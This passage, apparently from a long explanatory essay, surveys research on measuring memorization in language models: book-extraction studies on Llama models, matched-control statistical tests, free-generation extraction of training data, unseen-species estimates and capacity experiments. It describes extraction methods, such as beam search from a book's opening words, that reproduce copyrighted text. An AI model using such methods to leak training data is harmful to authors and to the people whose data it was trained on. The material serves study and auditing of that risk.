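Counting near-copies made 1,606 more passages of *The Great Gatsby* extractable from Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-k sampling, because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most probable next tokens. Yet the model was often very likely to produce something almost identical. In one case, the only edit was a space after the dash in "money—that", and the near-verbatim probability was 0.777.

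The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had only 76 such passages. Exact matching therefore missed far more passages in the larger model, at least for this book. On Wikipedia, the exact text's share of the near-verbatim probability rose slightly with model size, so the pattern depends on the kind of text.

### Two hundred books

All these rates are averages over many passages, and an average can hide a text the model has memorized completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured individual books instead. They tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose half the books at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

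For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50, would produce exactly the next 50. Then they moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the calculation until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. The windows overlap heavily because a slightly different starting point can change the result, and nobody outside the company knows how the book was divided during training.

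They then calculated coverage, which is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one continuation with a probability above a chosen threshold. These are the results for two books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
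| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books, so the differences can't come from whether the books were in the training data. At the study's lowest threshold, 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96%. It had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Yet when the researchers drew passages at random from all of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from this model. If a company reported only that average, the figure would be accurate, but Orwell's publisher couldn't tell from it that the model had memorized nearly all of *1984*.

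Most of the books were more like *Sandman Slim*, and most models reproduced little of them beyond the copyright notice. Others fell in between. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size. Newer Llama models typically memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Popularity probably explains part of the difference between books, since popular books are quoted and copied more online, but the study doesn't establish why the models differ.

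The researchers checked for false positives in two ways. They ran the procedure on Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the procedure extracted only a few widely quoted passages, including some from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4's training data very likely included those passages from other sources. The researchers also tested Llama models on books from 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, the most probable passage, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes, had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

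The one-in-a-thousand threshold is therefore very cautious, and the coverage figures are almost certainly too low. Researchers can justify a much lower threshold by comparing each book with similar unseen text, as the next section explains.

Even with high coverage, someone might not be able to extract the book from the model, because the sliding windows use 50 tokens of the real text to get each new 50. A person would already need about half of the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B using only the opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", as the prompt. A program generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search and added them to the prompt before generating more. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter number.

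The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as spaces and capital letters. After the first few thousand tokens, the prompt contained no text that the researchers had taken from the book. Beam search involves no random choices, so the match was not due to chance. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) adds that the same code produced hundreds of pages of *1984* from the novel's first sentence. Both books are extreme cases, and the researchers warn that their *Harry Potter* result is not representative of most of the books they studied.

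### What a failed extraction rules out

Lemley and Cooper describe a similar attempt with *Sandman Slim*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences and tried prompts of several lengths, but the model never reproduced the book. It wrote a different story in a similar style, which included the names James Stark and Sandman Slim even though neither was in the prompt. The model evidently had some information about the novel, perhaps from reviews or summaries, although Lemley and Cooper found no memorized wording.

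Llama did train on the novel, so failing to reproduce a text doesn't rule out that it was in the training data. As Lemley and Cooper note, it doesn't rule out memorization either. With the weights, a researcher can calculate exactly how many attempts a user would need with a given prompt and decoding method. Without the weights, a tester can use the attempts formula in reverse. If 299 independent attempts with the same prompt all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the probability of success with that prompt is below about 1%.

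A tester can't infer much about other prompts from either result. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A tester who had stopped at 50 tokens would have missed most of the memorized text. But some long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prompt length the researchers tried. With a commercial assistant, safety training or a filter may also have blocked the output, as in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

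In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues say that a result below their threshold is no evidence against memorization. This seems slightly too strong. If a method usually finds memorized text, a failure should make memorization less likely, just as a negative result on a good medical test makes a disease less likely. How much less likely depends on the method's false negative rate, which nobody has measured for a model like Llama 3.1 70B.

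The same study suggests that false negatives can be very common. Cooper and colleagues calculated that, with 100,000 attempts at each passage, Llama 3.1 70B would have at least a 95% chance of exactly reproducing passages covering 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% with up to five edits. But passages covering 68.5% of the book had a higher generation probability than anything in a comparable book that the model had not seen, which is evidence of exact memorization. More than four fifths of that text would therefore have failed a test for exact extraction with 100,000 attempts per passage.

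## Telling memory from good prediction

A model can write out a passage from its training data without having memorized it. The easiest way to make this happen is to put the passage in the prompt and ask for it back. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them exactly. It repeated 70.1% of them, but it also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 openings from entries that postdate its training data, so the result shows only that the model can copy text from its prompt.

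Carlini and others wrote the first paper on extracting training text from language models in 2021. They defined a string as extractable if some prompt made it the model's most probable output, and acknowledged in a footnote that the prompt "Repeat the following sentence", followed by the string, would make any string extractable. To avoid this loophole, they used only short prompts.

Short prompts don't solve the problem, as the optimized prompts for the Wayne Gretzky and Jalen Brunson quotations show. The search found a 14-token prompt for Gretzky's 17-token line and a 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23-token remark, so both quotations counted as memorized, even though Llama 2 13B could not have seen Brunson's. The Brunson prompt looks like gibberish, but it contains "allowed", "worst", "go do" and "possible scenario", which all appear in the remark, so the search had put part of the answer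 in the prompt.

This result comes from a single unseen quotation, so it shows that the method can produce false positives but not how often it does. Cooper and colleagues also had to change the test for success, because the original code often accepted prompts that failed when the model generated text. For both quotations, they instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token.

Schwarzschild and colleagues, who devised the method in 2024, tested it for false positives on random strings of tokens and on sentences from recent news articles, and it counted none of them as memorized. But they ran these tests only on Pythia models, while their main results came from other models. Random tokens are also far harder to predict than a pithy remark by an athlete, so a method could pass the test on random tokens and still give false positives on famous quotations.

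### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues propose running the same procedure on training texts and on matched controls, which are texts that the model didn't train on but that resemble the training texts in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score. A training text counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the controls. Copying, clichés and leading prompts can raise a text's probability whether or not the model trained on it. Because they also raise the controls' scores, researchers don't need a separate rule against each.

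The remaining question is how much higher a text must score. For texts drawn from a large collection, Cooper and colleagues answer it with a conformal test, a statistical method that uses only the ranking of the scores:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the way of scoring. The score is usually the generation probability.
2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α.
3. Collect *N* matched controls and score them.
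4. Calculate *K* from the formula below, where the brackets mean rounding down.
5. Sort the control scores from highest to lowest, and take the *K*-th highest as the threshold.
6. Score the passage under test in the same way, and call it memorized only if its score is above the threshold. A tie doesn't count.

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor$$

Suppose a researcher has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. Then *K* = ⌊0.01 × 1,000⌋ = 10, and the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. If that score is 0.002, a passage counts as memorized only when its generation probability is greater than 0.002.

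This limits false positives to 1%. If the passage under test is a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, adding it to them gives 1,000 scores, and it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The passage is the extra one in *N* + 1. It can beat the tenth-highest control only by ranking in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only lower the false-positive rate.

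The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the lowest usable rate is 0.1%. A rate of 0.05% gives *K* = 0, so there is no threshold and the test can never detect memorization.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The ranking argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable: if the passage were not in the training data, every ordering of its score and the control scores would be equally likely. The assumption fails if the controls are systematically harder to predict than the passage. The threshold is then too low, and the true false-positive rate can exceed the chosen rate.

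Hayes and colleagues' comparison of Enron emails with a spam-filter collection may have this weakness, because office email may be easier to predict. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Both comparisons are useful sanity checks, but they can't provide a reliable false-positive rate.

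Controls that were in the training data cause the opposite error. They tend to score high, which raises the threshold and makes the test miss more memorized text.

Even with perfect matching, the true rate varies with the set of controls the researcher happens to draw, and the chosen rate is the average over all possible sets. With 5,000 controls and a chosen rate of 0.1%, the true rate will be above 0.1% for 44% of sets. It will be at most 0.18% for 95% of sets, so this is a fairly small problem.

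A larger limitation is that the guarantee applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 10,000 unseen passages at a 1% false-alarm rate should expect about 100 false alarms. If the collection also held 100 memorized passages and the test caught every one, about half of its positive results would still be wrong. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 5,000 passages below 0.1%, a researcher would need about five million controls. Other statistical procedures limit the share of positive results that are wrong and need far fewer controls, but Cooper and colleagues did not apply them.

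### Why short matches mislead

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, using their 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and the 5,000 later ones as controls. With greedy decoding and 50-token prompts, the ten-token endings mentioned earlier compare with 50-token endings as follows:

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the reproduced passages |
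|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that the controls can establish. At 50 tokens, it is based on one control out of 5,000. That passage contained older text that was probably in the training data, so the real floor is even lower.

The 50-token test finds more memorization than the ten-token test when the researchers use generation probabilities and hold false positives to about 0.1% at both lengths, although the rate for training passages alone is ten times as high at ten tokens. Many unseen ten-token endings are so predictable that an ending needs a probability of 0.95 to count as memorized, while at 50 tokens about one in 112,000 is enough. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 2.64% of the 50-token endings count as memorized, compared with 1.06% of the ten-token endings.

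Longer endings make it easier to tell memorized text from merely predictable text, because the ratio between their probabilities compounds with each token. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.95, and each token of a similar unseen passage 0.5. The memorized passage is about 600 times as probable after 10 tokens, and almost 90 trillion times as probable after 50.

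The matched comparison also helps separate memorization from the general skill of larger models. Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each size of OLMo 2, so a model that predicts all Wikipedia text better is held to a higher threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of passages that counted as memorized still rose from 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 9.08% at 13 billion and 11.38% at 32 billion. At a rate of 0.1%, the two larger models were both at about 3.7%, so the effect of size is clear overall but not at every setting.

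Many published claims rest on matches even shorter than ten tokens. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) measures how much of a book a model has memorized by counting every run of five or more words that the output shares with the book. Five words are about seven tokens. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure can't distinguish memorization from coincidence. Any competent writer of English could produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table". *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also gave each model 100 attempts at every excerpt and accepted matches from anywhere in the book, which made coincidental matches more likely.

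The prompts make this worse, because each one was a detailed summary of the excerpt the model was supposed to reproduce. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a night-time trip to the marsh, a model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without remembering the book. The study removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch a sentence the model assembled from words scattered through the prompt.

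Cooper points out that the study reports 20% to 51% of a book as memorized in 24 of its 243 results, although no output in those results matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Some other outputs matched for hundreds of words, and Cooper accepts those as genuine extraction. The criticism doesn't establish how much of the reported coverage is false. Measuring that would require repeating the whole procedure, including the summaries and the further training, on books published after the models' original training. Any coverage found for those books would be the false-positive level.

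Cooper allows that many short matches could add up to good evidence if researchers calibrated them in this way. The usual 50-token minimum is therefore best understood as a safeguard for studies without good controls, not as the length at which memorization begins.

### Four books and their controls

The conformal test suits questions about a collection, such as how much of Wikipedia a model has memorized, but a publisher usually wants to know about one book. For that, Cooper and colleagues use what they call a census. They score every part of the book and compare the scores with those for a book the model can't have seen.

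They chose four books that were in Llama 3.1's training data and matched each with a later book by the same author. They paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets* (2025), Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* with *The Message* (2024), and Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* with *The Oligarch's Daughter* (2025). The Brown and Collins pairs each belong to a single series, so the paired books share characters as well as style.

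They scored every book with the same sliding windows they used in their study of 200 books. They set the threshold at the highest score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

A single famous quotation in the control could have raised this threshold to nearly 1. The researchers therefore had Claude search the web for the origins of the control's highest-scoring passages, checked each result by hand, and removed the passages that came from earlier sources. They left quotations in the training books, so some of the text counted as memorized in Coates's book may be speeches or scripture that the model learned elsewhere.

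These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with coverage calculated as before:

| Book in the training data | Threshold from the control | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

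A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token window is tiny, but it works out to an average of about 0.38 per token. With quotations removed, no window of Brown's new novel had a higher probability. In *The Da Vinci Code*, the windows above that probability together cover more than two thirds of the book.

The Wikipedia threshold for endings of the same length was at least 16 orders of magnitude higher. The experiments used different models and different rules for setting the threshold, which explains some of the gap. Encyclopedia entries are probably also much more formulaic than novels. A threshold set on one kind of text could therefore be badly wrong for another.

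The census has no certified false-positive rate. Overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples, so the ranking argument doesn't apply. The threshold is the highest score that one control book reached, and a different control book might have reached a higher one.

Matching by author also doesn't control for how much has been written about each book. Reviews, summaries and film scripts of *The Da Vinci Code* have been online for two decades, so a model may find its names and plot easier to predict than those of a 2025 novel, without having memorized any of the wording. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, supplied the hero's name in *Sandman Slim* but not the novel's text. A few familiar names could lift a passage slightly above the threshold.

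The last column of the table is reassuring on this point, since most of the coverage remained even when Cooper and colleagues required a probability 100,000 times as high. The results for *Killer Instinct* are reassuring too. It is also an older book that was in the training data, yet only one of its windows cleared the threshold and the rest looked just like the unseen Finder novel, so being older than its control was evidently not enough to make a book look memorized.

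### Memorized but out of reach

Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* would never appear in the model's output in practice. By the attempts formula, 100,000 attempts can reliably reproduce only passages with a generation probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵, which make up 12.3% of the book. Another 56.2% falls below that probability but above the memorization threshold. The model predicts these passages far too well for unseen text, but not well enough to reproduce them by sampling.

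Cooper and colleagues therefore define extractable memorization by two requirements:

- **Memorization.** The passage scores above a threshold from a matched comparison.
- **Realistic reproduction.** A fixed procedure produces the passage within a stated number of attempts, with a stated probability that is close to 1.

A model can reproduce text it hasn't memorized. For example, it will readily finish a standard line from an office email that it never saw. It can also memorize a passage that it has no realistic chance of generating, such as one from *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

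This definition is stricter than an earlier one that researchers have used for attacks on commercial chatbots. Under the earlier definition, a training text is extractable if an adversary can construct any prompt that produces it, even "Repeat after me" followed by the text itself. The new definition still allows any kind of prompt, as long as researchers use it the same way on the controls.

The new definition also changes what memorization requires. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) had defined a text as memorized when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, by any means. Under the new definition, a text is memorized if the model gives it an unusually high probability, and only extractability depends on getting the text out.

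The limit of 100,000 attempts is only an illustrative choice, and the decoding method also matters. Cooper and colleagues applied their beam search to the same novel, using about as much compute per passage as 20 random samples. It recovered exact text covering 10.4% of the book, including 1.8% that random sampling would not have reached within 100,000 attempts. The definition therefore allows any decoding method that uses comparable compute.

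The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% could matter a great deal in court. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, although they find this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.) Under that approach, the smaller figure is closer to the legally relevant one. The Munich court treated encoding as separate from output, which suggests that the larger figure is more relevant. But the judges in that case had seen recognizable lyrics in the model's output, and it is hard to know how they would have ruled on a passage that no one could get the model to write.

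### When there is no good control

Researchers cannot find a true matched control for the Sherlock Holmes stories, because the existing stories are almost certainly in every large model's training data and Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another. The same is true of most famous older texts, which are also the texts a model is most likely to have memorized.

The best substitute is a looser comparison, such as mysteries by other writers that the model hasn't seen, or a broad sample of recent English prose. Researchers can also make the threshold stricter to allow for the poor match. Cooper and colleagues did something similar when they applied the highest of their four book thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every book. If a Holmes passage cleared such a threshold by many orders of magnitude, it would be hard to explain by Doyle's style alone. Barely clearing it would show little, since stock Victorian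 phrases might be easier to predict than anything in the comparison text.

Recent texts that repeat older ones are also a problem here. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Outsiders can't search undisclosed training data for every copy, but they can at least inspect the highest-scoring controls, which distort the results most.

### Why failing the test proves little

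Those 12 controls also show how easily the test can miss memorized text. At the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest control score, only 0.44% of the training passages counted as memorized after subtracting the false-positive rate. When Cooper and colleagues removed the 12 controls, without changing the model or the training passages, the figure rose to 3.06%. More than four fifths of the passages that passed the second time had failed the first time because of a flaw in the controls.

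The test can also miss a passage that the model has memorized if the passage is easy to predict. Suppose OLMo 2 has stored a common ten-token phrase and gives it a probability of 0.9. The threshold at that length is 0.95, because some unseen phrases score that high, so the test misses the stored phrase. No choice of false-positive rate fixes this, because a threshold low enough to catch the stored phrase would also flag unseen ones.

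Other passages fail because the prompt is too short or the decoding method rules them out, as in the extraction experiments.

Failing to detect memorization across a whole book is more informative than failing to detect it in one passage. The test covered thousands of windows from *Killer Instinct*, and almost none stood out from the unseen novel, *The Oligarch's Daughter*. It is reasonable to conclude that Llama 3.1 70B memorized much less of *Killer Instinct* than of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the test prompted for each window in only one way, and it would have missed any memorization too weak to make a passage more predictable than the most predictable passages in the unseen novel.

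## Estimating how much memorized text remains unfound

A failed test can't show that a particular passage is absent from a model, but testers can still try to estimate how much memorized text they have missed overall. Ecologists face the same problem when they have found some of the species in a forest and want to know how many they haven't found. Researchers have tried the ecologists' methods on language models, and also tried to measure how much a model can store in total.

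### A billion tokens from each model

Most of the extraction tests described so far start from a known passage and check whether the model completes it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, instead let models write freely and then searched the output for training text, so they could find passages that nobody had thought to test.

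The researchers prompted nine models with public training data, from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families, with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until each had generated a billion tokens. They counted a string as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared word for word in the training data. They chose 50 because news articles written after the largest training sets were collected had no overlap with them longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe.

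To search so much text, they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can then look up a string much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, halving the remaining range at each step. With a trillion positions, this takes about 40 steps.

These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Share of output copied from training data | Different 50-token strings found |
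|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

The strings overlap, so a single memorized passage of 200 tokens adds 151 of them to the count.

Earlier researchers confirmed about 600 memorized examples from GPT-2 by checking its output by hand with Google searches. Nasr and colleagues ran the attack on the same model, checked the output automatically against nine terabytes of web text, and found 165,628 memorized strings. They generated more text and counted in different units, but the earlier figure was evidently low largely because the researchers couldn't check enough of the output by hand.

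### A ranking that reversed

The number of distinct memorized strings kept growing almost linearly even after several hundred billion generated tokens, but the rate differed between models. After the first billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B seemed to have memorized more than the larger GPT-Neo 6B. As the researchers generated more text, growth in Pythia's count slowed sooner, and GPT-Neo's count overtook it.

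The number of different memorized strings a tester finds depends on how often the model writes memorized text and how often that text is new to the tester. In the first billion tokens, Pythia wrote about twice as much memorized text as GPT-Neo but only 37% more different strings, so it repeated itself more. When Nasr and colleagues plotted different strings against memorized output instead of total output, GPT-Neo had more at every point. A high rate of memorized output lets a tester find strings quickly, but it is weak evidence of how many the model has memorized.

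### Why the fish-counting method fails

Ecologists often use mark-and-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark *N* fish, put them back, and later catch *K* fish, of which *L* have marks. The estimated population is *NK/L*. If they mark 100 fish and find marks on 20 of the next 100 they catch, the estimate is 100 × 100/20, or 500.

This method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model is far more likely to write some memorized strings than others. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 common strings and 99,000 rare ones, and 90% of its memorized output comes from the common ones. A tester who collects two batches of 1,000 memorized outputs will find about 694 different strings in each, and about 352 of them will be in both. The formula gives a total of about 1,400, but the true total is 100,000. Nasr and colleagues rejected the method for this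 reason.

A tester can also apply the capture-recapture formula, which estimates fish populations from two catches, to the results of two extraction methods. Nasr and colleagues took training passages that others had already tested on GPT-Neo 6B with the standard extraction test, which extracted 5,010 of them. Free generation produced only 1,799 of those, despite several hundred billion tokens of output, but it also produced 618 that the standard test had missed. Applying the formula to these counts suggests that both methods missed about 1,100 more. The real number is probably higher, because both methods work best on passages with many copies in the training data and so tend to miss the same ones.

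### What the single sightings reveal

A better method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the finds that have appeared only once:

$$P(\text{next find is new}) \approx \frac{\text{number of strings seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of finds, including repeats}}$$

Suppose a tester finds memorized strings 1,000 times, counting repeats, and 300 of those strings turn up only once. The chance that the next find is new is about 300/1,000, or 30%.

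The reason is that if a find picked at random from the 1,000 had come last, it would have been new only if its string didn't appear among the other 999, which is true of 300 finds. The strings don't have to be equally likely, but the finds must be independent, and finds of overlapping strings from one passage are not.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the estimate's margin of error. With 1,000 independent finds, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, and with 100,000 the margin falls to 1.6 points.

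The 30% is a probability, not the share of memorized strings that remain unfound. It could come from 500 moderately rare unfound strings or from five million extremely rare ones. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes between the chance that the next find is new, the number of new finds in a longer search, and the total number of things that exist. A tester needs the total to know how much is left, and it is the hardest of the three to estimate.

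For a longer search, Good and Toulmin proposed a formula in 1956. If the new search is *r* times as long as the first, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ are the numbers of different strings seen once, twice and three times, the expected number of new strings is

$$r\varphi_1 - r^2\varphi_2 + r^3\varphi_3 - \dots$$

Suppose the 1,000 finds consist of 300 strings seen once, 100 seen twice, 50 seen three times and 7 seen 50 times each. For a second search of equal length, the formula predicts 300 − 100 + 50 − 7, or 243 new strings. For a search ten times as long, the last term becomes −7 × 10⁵⁰, so the formula predicts a negative number of new strings, which is impossible.

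Later versions reduce the weight of the unstable terms, but the range of their predictions is still limited. Eriksson explains that, without further assumptions, the longest search whose results anyone can predict reliably, as a multiple of the first search, grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Going from a thousand observations to a million roughly doubles that multiple. The subtitle of *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), "A bird in the hand is worth log *n* in the bush", refers to this limit.

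### Predicted and actual totals

Nasr and colleagues extended Good and Turing's method by simulation. A program simulated the next find, using the estimated chance that it would be new, then added it to the record, updated the estimate and repeated the process many times. From the first billion tokens generated by GPT-Neo 6B, this method predicted about 3.6 million different memorized strings, but the researchers found more than 30 million after generating 500 times as much text. Three other estimators from ecology did worse, predicting 2.3 to 2.5 million.

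The prediction for GPT-Neo became accurate only after about 500 million memorized outputs, likely because seeing a string once gives almost no information about how rare it is. The string might appear once per billion tokens, or it might be one of a thousand strings that each appear once per trillion. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tried a similar method on knowledge instead of exact text. They asked chatbots 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference sites, and estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many queries. GPT-3.5 had listed 868 theorems and GPT-4o 702, but the estimated totals reversed the ranking, with 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o.

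The method predicted held-out answers well, but the researchers tested it only on searches up to three times as long as the first, not 100 times as long. The estimates also don't measure everything a model knows. The estimated total was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. The gap is probably because Claude kept repeating the same few answers, not because it knew so much less mathematics. Li and colleagues found that clearer prompts and more random sampling raised the estimates.

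### When a test suite stops finding new things

If a safety team has run thousands of tests and every recent failure repeats an earlier one, Good and Turing's method implies that the next test of the same kind is unlikely to reveal anything new. *STADS* (2018) recommends this calculation for fuzzing, in which a program tests software for faults by feeding it generated inputs. Faults may remain even when fuzzing finds none, and the chance of a new discovery gives a measure of that risk.

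That chance can matter even when it is small. As with failed extraction attempts, 299 repeats in a row show only that it is probably below about 1%. If it were one in a million per query, a service that answers a billion queries a day would still produce about a thousand new failures daily.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of input the tester used. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that random inputs from a fuzzer don't show how often people will meet a fault. It recommends using reports from real users instead, and treats the share of faults seen once as an upper bound on the risk that a user meets an undiscovered fault. That share is an upper bound only on average, and in the paper's simulation with 25 reports, it fell below the true risk almost half the time.

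Someone who deliberately searches for a harmful output uses prompts that are even less like the test inputs. For example, ChatGPT wrote out almost no training text in response to ordinary prompts, but Nasr and colleagues found an unusual prompt that made it write out training text. So even when a test suite stops producing new results, other kinds of prompts may still produce them.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

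Researchers can also approach the question by measuring how much a model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings. As with the random-number canaries, a model can predict such strings only by memorizing them.

They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. It takes log₂(2,048), or 11, bits to specify one such token, and 704 bits to specify a string of 64. If a trained model gives the string *x* a probability *P(x)*, a compression program that uses the model can encode the string in −log₂ *P(x)* bits. The model has therefore memorized

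$$704 + \log_2 P(x) \text{ bits}$$

of it. If the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, the model has memorized 604 of the 704 bits.

Morris and colleagues added up these bits over all the training strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger training sets. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

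At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves about 0.002 bits per token, so the model can't have memorized most of its training text. In the test on Dan Brown's unseen novel, no 50-token passage had a probability above 10⁻²¹, so memorizing one completely would take at least 70 bits. If the 8-billion-parameter model stored nothing else, it could hold at most about 400 million such passages, or 0.14% of its training tokens.

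This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million parameters. The 3.6 bits are also a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. The only strict upper limit is the size of the weights, which is 16 gigabytes for this model at 16 bits per parameter.

### Disputes over the number

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got a similar result in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* When they trained all the weights of a small model on random strings, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, up from 3.04 after a sixteenth of the training. They also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending partly on where in the network they were.

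Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* to small models that memorized random answers to short inputs, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. At 0.785 to 3.95 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model would be able to memorize 0.8 to 4 gigabytes.

A more basic dispute is whether a model's capacity grows in proportion to its size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could memorize a given number of random facts. They argue that earlier studies tuned and trained their models too little. In their experiments, the number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with the width of the network, far faster than the number of parameters in its main layers.

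But that count leaves out the table that holds a set of weights for every person or place in the facts. The table made up 99% of the parameters in the largest experiment. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest sets of facts, and the figure showed signs of levelling off. This result fits the older view fairly well.

### A total without a list

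Even if a publisher knew a model's exact capacity for memorization, it would not be able to determine from that whether the model had memorized a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B has enough capacity to store either *1984* or *Sandman Slim* many times over, but it memorized nearly all of *1984* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

Averages can mislead in the same way. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large sets of real text without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. They concluded that all the successful extractions came from the models' general ability to predict text. The *1984* result is compatible with this finding, because a famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations, and the experiment had removed duplicates of that kind.

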